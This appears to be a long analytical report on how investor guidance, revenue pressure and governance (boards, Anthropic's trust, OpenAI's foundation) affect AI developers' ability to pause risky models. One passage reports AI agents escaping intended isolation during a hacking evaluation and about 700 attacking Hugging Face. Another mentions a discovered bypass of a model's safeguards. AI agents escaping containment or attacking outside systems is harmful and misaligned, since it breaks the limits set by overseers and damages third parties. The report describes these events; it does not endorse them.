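| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | A $200 million contract, and billions by its own account | Run-rate revenue more than tripled by May |
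| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking ability | Undisclosed | $65 billion of new funding in May |
| Anthropic postponed a training run, disclosed October 2026 | Protection against theft | Later revenue | Unknown |
| The US government made Anthropic suspend two models, June 2026 | A way around one model's safeguards | Undisclosed | Quarterly revenue beat a reported projection |

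Most of the smaller cases come from the companies' own announcements. An Anthropic executive gave the estimate for Chinese-owned customers to the *Financial Times*.

Nine voluntary decisions are too few for statistical analysis, and four of them are Anthropic's. The list probably misses delays that companies never announced. None of the nine isolates the effect of guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI had published no revenue forecasts, and Google's parent, Alphabet, forecasts its capital spending but not its revenue. Microsoft and Meta forecast quarterly revenue, but the services they switched off were far too small to endanger it.

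### The model Anthropic withheld

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and tests, that it decided not to release the model generally because of the model's "large increase in capabilities." The company wanted to develop better safeguards first, according to a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. He thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

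Selected organizations could use the model to find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Beyond that, it charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that customers sent and $125 per million that the model produced, so the restricted release could bring in some revenue.

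Anthropic has not published an estimate of what a general release of Mythos would have earned. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity startup, who shared the company's safety concerns but also thought it probably lacked the computing capacity to serve the model widely. Whaling was guessing from outside the company, but if he was right, not releasing Mythos widely cost Anthropic less than it seems, because customers of older models were already paying to use the chips it would have needed.

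Investors were eager to fund Anthropic after the decision. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. That revenue had been about $30 billion in early April.

Rapid sales growth can explain the whole increase in Anthropic's valuation, so the increase was not necessarily a reward for caution. In February, investors valued the company at $380 billion, or 27 times its run-rate revenue of $14 billion. In May, they valued it at about 21 times revenue. This drop is poor evidence that investors penalized caution, because they often pay a lower multiple as a company grows. Investors also had reason to expect a short delay. Fortune (2026) reported in late May that Anthropic was promising a wide release within weeks.

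With Mythos, Anthropic also largely avoided the problem in Stein's model, where investors can't distinguish a healthy company from one that is hiding a weakness. Anthropic published test results and dozens of outside organizations used Mythos, so withholding it advertised its strength. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the restricted release was good for Anthropic's brand and would appeal to companies' security chiefs. A developer that withheld an ordinary model, or stopped training before it had a model to show, could expect much less credit for its caution.

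### The Pentagon's terms and the June suspension

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms cost it a $200 million contract, less than 0.5% of the run-rate revenue it reported in May. The company said billions of dollars were at risk. Most of that would be lost through other customers, and those losses may take longer to appear. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the dispute, as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

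*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers and investors rewarded this refusal because they could see it, whereas outsiders rarely notice restraint during development. In October 2024, after Anthropic changed its safety framework, SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. SaferAI cut it again to 1.7 a year later, but Anthropic's valuation kept rising throughout. The essay's contrast is plausible, but demand for Anthropic's coding tools was growing so fast that it could have hidden either a reward or a penalty.

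The June suspension gives a rough idea of what it costs to take a leading model off the market. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the company restored general access to Fable on July 1.

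*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* put Anthropic's revenue projection for the second quarter at $10.9 billion. The third-quarter figure was $16.8 billion, 45% higher than the second quarter's, which implies that the company took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. It beat the projection by roughly 6%, even though its two best models were unavailable for the last 18 days of that quarter. This was an easy case because customers had used the new models for only three days and could go back to older ones. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would cost far more.

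Some observers saw a threat to Anthropic's share sale. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether the company's valuation accounted for the risk that the government could switch off its main product overnight. David Linthicum, an analyst she interviewed, thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in the same way. That risk could make longer testing the cheaper choice. But the criticism concerned Anthropic's relations with the government, so it shows little about how investors would treat a voluntary pause.

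### Do investors pay less for a cautious company?

If investors disliked caution, they might pay less for each dollar of a cautious company's revenue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its shares.

The prices investors paid in spring 2026 do not clearly show that they punish caution. They valued Anthropic at 21 times run-rate revenue in May. In March they had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, 34 times the $25 billion run-rate revenue it had reported a month earlier. But OpenAI's own figures seem to leave out some revenue that Anthropic's include, which would explain why its reported totals differ, at $68 billion and $50 billion. If the two measures differed by the same proportion in February, investors paid about 25 times comparable revenue for OpenAI. The remaining gap between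 the companies is small enough that differences in products or timing could explain it.

Daily share prices measure investors' reactions more directly, but only for listed companies, and the clearest examples are old. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Alphabet's shares barely moved that day or the next. The following Monday, as criticism spread, they fell more than 4%, which reduced the company's market value by roughly $90 billion. Investors may have worried more about the quality of Google's AI than about the halt.

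Two other episodes suggest that investors care about signs of weakness. In February 2023, Google hurried to present a rival to ChatGPT, and an advertisement for it contained a factual error. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% in a day. In May 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and Meta's shares fell about 2%. A company that delays a model for safety would want to show investors that its reason is different from Meta's.

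### Hurried releases, and who caused the hurry

The best-documented example since 2025 is at OpenAI. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was under pressure to keep its lead over competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, so shorter tests were not necessarily worse.

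That same month, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. It later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because users in trials liked the update. The documented pressure in this case came from users' approval.

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests.

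In the earlier decision rule, rivals raise L, the profit a company loses by pausing, because customers may switch and never return. Investors can add K, the extra penalty for missing a forecast. A company with no shareholders would still face pressure from rivals. OpenAI had no public revenue forecast in 2025, and Alphabet never gives one, so guidance can't be why either company is hurrying.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public statements, governance documents and reports of controversies. He also points to competition, concluding that when it is strong it can weaken the influence of ethics and safety staff, for example by leaving less time for their reviews, even when a company keeps its formal procedures. But public documents rarely show why managers made a decision, and Frimpong didn't compare the four companies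 with any that faced little competition.

The news site The State of AI reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, described the company's safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

Pressure from investors and pressure from rivals are hard to separate completely, because investors judge AI developers against each other. The release of Anthropic's Fable 5 illustrates this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In the two weeks before the release, the company also announced its $65 billion funding round and filed confidentially to sell shares.

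A public promise to launch within weeks is somewhat like financial guidance, since a delay would have broken it. But no published document shows that the promise or the fundraising led Anthropic to rush its testing. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch. It also says that the bypass Amazon found gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

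### The case that safety pays

Anthropic tells investors and customers that it wants AI companies to compete on safety, which it calls a "race to the top". Safety could help Anthropic financially because businesses provide about 80% of its revenue. A bank or hospital that builds an AI model into its operations can lose money when the model makes a serious mistake, so it should be willing to pay more for a reliable one.

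Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argues in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that misbehaving models are an investment risk. He expects the damage to appear as lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower adoption or lost trust. But he also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. An investor who weighs both risks might penalize a reckless launch or a long delay.

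A delay also costs a company less when its customers can't easily leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but says switching costs last longer because companies have built Anthropic's coding tool into their software and compliance systems. These customers are unlikely to leave over a few weeks' delay, but for the same reason they may also stay after an accident.

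In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Businesses without this cover would bear more of the cost of an accident, so they might demand safer models.

But customers do not welcome every safeguard. Fable's filters are designed to block some harmless requests so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. The filter that Anthropic added to end the June suspension flagged routine coding work even more often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic was adjusting its safeguards and cutting some prices in response to customers' concerns. Business customers seem less willing to pay for a model that refuses their work than for one that makes few mistakes.

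### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines the argument about customers mathematically. It considers one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and chooses how much to produce.

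A business's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / E^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, E is the amount of effective safety training, and β is how quickly more training reduces accidents. Effective training comes from two sources:

E = k + n^ρ

Here k is the business's own training and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general training fits each business's needs less well than that business's own data does.

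Only the businesses pay for accidents in the main version of the model. The developer still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves its customers money and it can charge them a higher fee. But it shares that saving with its customers. If the developer charges a flat subscription and the businesses still do some safety training themselves, it invests this fraction of the amount that would maximize the industry's combined profit:

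φ^(1 / (1 − ρ))

where φ is the developer's bargaining power, which determines its share of the gain. If φ and ρ are both one half, the fraction is a quarter. The businesses make up the missing training, so the final level of safety stays the same. But each of them pays separately for work the developer could have done once for everyone.

Competition makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because each hopes to take sales from the others. But very strong competition can reduce their profits so much that total investment falls. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards, audits and higher fines do not reduce safety and can increase it, although strict rules might drive the developer out of the market.

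Tsoy's model supports the idea that accident costs can reach a developer through its prices, even if nobody sues it. The model is less useful for predicting pauses. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, but Fable's filters did reduce its usefulness. In his model, safety work doesn't delay a launch, and the developer has no shareholders or published forecast. He also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only ordinary errors such as bad advice or toxic language.

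### What has the Hugging Face attack cost OpenAI?

An accident in July 2026 provides a partial test of whether the market punishes carelessness. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

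OpenAI's customers did not leave in large numbers. Its annualized revenue grew 77% during the third quarter, which began just as the attack took place. News reports blamed the later slowdown on its newest model.

The legal costs are only beginning. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act caps fines for such companies at 3% of worldwide revenue. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, roughly the cash it expected to use up every 12 days in 2026.

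So far, this accident has probably cost OpenAI much less than a long launch delay would have. That cost could still rise a lot if California wins or if insurers and customers change their terms. But California took about four months to sue, longer than a financial quarter, so a manager trying to meet a quarterly forecast would feel the cost of a delay immediately and the cost of an accident much later.

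The agents attacked during a test, so the case does not directly compare a hurried launch with a careful one. Better isolation might have stopped them, but delaying a model's sale would not have.

### Anthropic's record share sale

Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, above its announced range. The Associated Press reported that the company raised about $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. The prospectus available to buyers warned of catastrophic or existential risks and of launch delays. The share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That was close to the multiple private investors had paid in May.

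Investors may accept caution, and perhaps value it, since they bought shares in a company that had recently refused the Pentagon, withheld its best model and told them it might do something similar again. Alternatively, they may not have expected the company's warnings to affect their returns. Chakravorti objected that the filing describes the risks to investors at great length and says little about the risks to everyone else.

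An investor can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still pay almost full price for an AI company's shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported. An investor who sees a 10% chance of a disaster that bankrupts Anthropic but leaves the rest of the economy intact should pay about 10% less for its shares. If the disaster would kill everyone, the investor has no financial reason to pay less, since cash and bonds would be equally worthless. Most of the harm in either disaster would fall on people who don't own the shares.

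People also disagree about whether Anthropic is cautious. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the first day of trading, demanding a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause human extinction. Investors who agreed that Anthropic was racing ahead may have bought its shares for that reason.

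The share price has been too erratic since the sale to settle the question. It closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, fell below it within a week, and was about 45% above it on December 4. If Anthropic had announced a short safety delay in those two weeks, the effect on the price would have been hard to distinguish from the other swings.

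## Who at an AI company can decide to miss a target?

At most AI companies, the chief executive or other senior managers decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, and the board can overrule them. US law lets directors accept a missed forecast for the sake of safety, but it seldom requires them to. Anthropic's investors cannot vote out the board, so a costly pause there depends mainly on its seven co-founders and a trust with no financial stake in the company.

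### What directors may do, and what they must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The board of Tamarack, the invented developer with a $20 billion quarterly forecast, might read its testers' report, ask what a delay would cost and vote to wait 90 days. Tamarack would give up about $1.5 billion in profit and miss its forecast, but a shareholder who sued over the vote would almost certainly lose. The rule would protect the board equally if it read the same report and voted to launch.

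Directors of an ordinary corporation need to connect a decision to shareholders' interests. This is harder when most of the harm would fall on other people. If Tamarack would bear only 1% of a $200 billion disaster, a week of testing with a 1% chance of averting it would be worth $20 million to the company and $2 billion to society, but would cost the company $120 million in profit. A board that wrote down this calculation and paused anyway would have a weaker legal defense, although judges rarely examine decisions that closely and directors can usually cite the company's reputation or the risk of regulation.

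A public benefit corporation removes that difficulty. Its directors must balance harm to other people against shareholders' money, so they can count the full $2 billion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Twitter as another example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). He says its directors had little choice but to sell when Elon Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed whether Musk was a suitable owner.

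The balancing duty is easy to satisfy. Under the Delaware statute, directors meet it if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve their decision. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a rushed release could not. At a listed company, the shareholders suing need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. Many investors could therefore bring a case, but few would win.

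Directors also have to watch for danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit continue because the board appeared to have no system for hearing about food safety problems, the company's most important risk. In 2021, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. The judge also found it plausible that the directors had ignored the warning from the first 737 MAX crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

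An AI developer's board could face a similar suit if it never asked about dangerous capabilities. But a board that receives regular safety reports and still approves a risky launch to reach a revenue target has probably met the standard, unless it knowingly lets the company break the law. That exception may matter more now that a California law, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

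### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and it sold only Class A to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
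| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would rarely change the outcome, as Lichtenberg notes. Two of its largest investors, Amazon and Google, hold non-voting stock.

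Each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F share. They have pledged to donate 80%, which would reduce their personal losses when the share price falls. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, however, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. A split among the founders over a pause could therefore give outside investors influence over three board seats. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

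The trust is the main check on the founders. In October 2026, it had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz, the commentator who read the filing closely, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not one focused on AI safety.

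The trust has only partial control over one of the four seats that news reports usually say it fills on Anthropic's seven-member board. As Ortutay explains, the trust elects three directors outright, and other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent before anyone can take the seat or lose it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally wants independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

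If the three directors the trust elects outright wanted 90 more days of testing and the other three wanted to release the model, the seventh director would break the tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. If the new charter kept that rule and the seventh seat were empty, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could approve a launch that half the board opposed.

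### Can the founders get rid of the trust?

The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, sees this as a weakness. He told NPR that if people at the company disagreed about whether to hold a model back for a couple of months, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

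Tallarita's argument is strongest when it concerns the threat of removal. Trustees who know that the founders can remove them may avoid a confrontation, and nobody outside would see that happen. Actually dissolving the trust would be harder, because any one founder could block it and a shareholder vote would attract attention. A lasting disagreement over how fast to build more powerful models is a more likely reason to try it than one quarter's revenue.

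Anthropic has answered its safety critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to show that developers can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remains "true to our vision". That doesn't address the dissolution clause. The filing comes closer. According to KSL, it includes an explanation that provisions for a future without the trust's special stock are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Flexibility is reasonable for a structure that may have to last decades, but it also makes the trust a weaker guarantee for anyone relying on it.

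Outsiders can now at least read the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the company filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had objected that Anthropic had not published them.

Few outside investors could sue to enforce the agreement. Sharma found that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of certain votes for at least a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The 10% is calculated without the founders' special share or any shares the trustees own. Even if half of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion in stock had no vote, 10% of the rest would cost $75 billion at the offer price. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to be in the dispute.

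### How Anthropic approves a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case what to do. Sharma explains that under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both to the board.

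The trust must approve a release only when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that the model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. In Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. Both can be right, because the trust can refuse to approve certain risk reports but otherwise has to act through directors. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go through the effort of removing them and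 might not be able to remove a majority.

The approval requirement is still valuable because trustees have no shares to protect. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust for "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. A decision to release a dangerous model because competitors have similar ones is a good example, and commercial pressure is likely to be strongest then.

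### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

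Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that the company stopping alone would not help anyone. Anthropic also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that it could not implement some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or other developers.

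A pause by one company may avert little harm if a rival releases a similar model a month later. In the earlier decision rule, this lowers p, the chance that the pause averts the harm, so even a developer that cared only about the public would pause less often. But this argument depends on judgments about rivals' models and intentions, and a company with revenue to protect will find it easy to believe that its rivals are close behind.

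The change also affects how much guidance can influence a decision. Under a fixed rule, the company must pause once a model crosses a threshold, whatever it has told investors about revenue. It can avoid the pause only by changing the rule, which requires a visible decision by the board. If the chief executive instead weighs the evidence case by case, the prospect of missing a forecast can tip a close decision without any change in policy. The old rule was never fully binding, however, because Anthropic could rewrite it.

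### The pledge on listing day

Dario Amodei made a new promise on November 19, the day trading began. He said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added, NPR reported.

The pledge is broader than the revised policy because it has no exception for what competitors do. But the company decides when it is confident enough. Investors would have trouble suing over the pledge, since it is mostly a statement of intention. A shareholder could cite it in a suit over the company's public purpose, but the court would still judge the directors by a lenient standard.

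The directors, who can dismiss a chief executive, are best placed to enforce it. The three whom the trust elects outright would need a fourth vote, either from the director in the shared seat or from one whom the founders had elected. If all seven founders agreed to release a model early, the trust could try to stop them, but no outside investor or member of the public could easily do so. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, reached a similar conclusion about the structure as a whole. In comments that Tangermann relayed, she said that people must either trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests or not.

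### OpenAI's foundation and its regulators

OpenAI's experience suggests that formal control is not always enough. On November 17, 2023, the company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he returned and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and many of them had shares to sell in a planned deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

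An independent review concluded that OpenAI's board had removed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or finances, so the episode is not an example of directors trying to miss a target. Employees also had other reasons to support Altman. But the board had the legal power to remove him and could not make the decision last once staff and investors opposed it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem, especially if a dispute threatened the value of employees' shares.

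When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's safety framework would allow. At the time of the reorganization, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

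The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured some of these terms before they agreed not to oppose the reorganization. They also required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. This rule is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. If OpenAI's directors followed it, neither the penalty for a missed forecast (K) nor the lost profit (L) could legitimately count against a safety delay.

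The agreements also give public officials with no financial interest in OpenAI a reason to intervene, but an attorney general would have to learn about a rushed decision and then prove that money had influenced it. Anthropic's trust agreement gives outsiders no comparable role.

OpenAI's arrangement is weaker in two other ways. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they could not oversee the company as outsiders. The Foundation held a stake of about 26% in the business, then worth roughly $130 billion, and relies on it to pay for its charitable work. Anthropic's trust has no such stake and gains nothing from a higher share price.

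### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The founders of Google and Meta have voting power similar to that of Anthropic's founders, but no trust chooses part of their boards. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than a seventh of the shares. Either company could be advised under its safety framework to hold back a model, and other investors could not vote out the board for following or ignoring that advice.

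Zuckerberg's record shows the strength and limits of this protection. On October 27, 2022, Meta's shares fell by nearly a quarter after the company reported weak results and forecast higher spending, much of it on virtual reality and AI. No shareholder could force Zuckerberg to change his plans, but two weeks later he announced 11,000 layoffs and lowered the top of the company's spending forecast. Slowing advertising sales had also given him reason to save money, but he clearly cared about investors' confidence.

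Microsoft has no controlling founder and one class of voting stock, so its shareholders can replace the board, and a small investor can gain influence by persuading large ones. In 2013, the hedge fund ValueAct secured the right to a board seat with less than 1% of the shares. Microsoft's directors would probably find a long and expensive halt harder to defend than Anthropic's directors would.

### Wealth, pay and new money

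Voting control keeps investors from firing the board, but employees and managers still lose money when the share price falls. Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. A 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million on the fifth of their shares they plan to keep. The founders are rich enough to ignore a bad quarter, though they may not want to.

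The pressure from other employees may be greater, because an engineer who plans to sell shares to buy a house next spring has more to lose from a short delay than a founder does. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. That is an average of about $44 million each, or $17 million if the total includes the founders' holdings. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. Tallarita warned that this could affect how staff approach safety decisions.

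Employees also have some say in Anthropic's governance through their Class E shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. The shares have no financial value, so those employees lose a vote but no money.

Staff can also push for caution. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and a rushed release could lead some of them to leave. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, spoke at the listing-day protest. But former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as its workforce has grown past 5,000.

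Executive pay is a more direct link between a forecast and a decision, but Anthropic's published pay terms are not clearly tied to revenue. Dario Amodei received $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and his sister Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million. Their salaries doubled to $1.4 million in July 2026, and they received new stock units. KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report, says some of these units depend on their staying at the company and others on its public listing, but mentions no sales or profit target. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received options on 1.4 million shares when he joined in 2024. All three would lose money if the shares fell, but it seems they would not lose a bonus just because the company missed a revenue forecast.

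Practice differs at the larger companies:

- Microsoft bases much of its executives' annual cash bonus on revenue and operating income, so a costly delay can directly reduce their pay.
- Alphabet ties part of the stock award of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to how its share returns compare with those of other large companies.
- Amazon's stock awards generally depend on how long executives stay.

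Changes in share prices can affect executives' pay more than any of these formulas. Pichai's reported pay for 2025 was $10.9 million, but on a measure that includes changes in the value of unvested shares it was $213.9 million, KSL reports. The same two figures for Andy Jassy of Amazon were $2.1 million and $13.2 million.

A bonus plan can also penalize managers for a safety failure. In 2024, after hackers breached Microsoft's systems, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus. He received about $5 million, roughly half of what the formula would have given him. But the board made that cut after the damage was public, and it would not have done so for a shortcut that caused no damage.

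A company that must raise more money also has to satisfy investors who have no votes, because they can refuse to buy. Anthropic has less need to worry about this than before its listing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it expected to retain about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private sale. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October, that makes nearly $250 billion. This is about 60% of the $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), but less than a third of the roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's wider count.

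Some of Anthropic's financing depends on private targets. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the public filing. If a pause made Anthropic miss one, it could lose funding when it needed it, even though these targets are not guidance. Zinner reports that Google's remaining commitment had fallen to $10 billion after the share sale. The sum at risk is therefore now about 4% of Anthropic's available cash.

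Anthropic's agreement with the chipmaker Broadcom could make a pause cheaper at first and more expensive later. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes instead of cash, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt. The rate is normally 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a Breach Period. If Anthropic had used the full $42 billion, a year's interest at 9% would add about $3.9 billion to its debt. So the company could stop selling a model for several months without finding cash for that rent, but its managers would know that the debt was growing.

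## Which remedies would loosen the constraint?

A company can change its forecasts or prepare for a delay without anyone's permission, but other remedies need the consent of suppliers, regulators or competitors. Most of them reduce K, the extra penalty for missing a forecast. Only a few reduce L, the profit a company loses by pausing, which is the larger cost of a long pause.

### Giving no guidance

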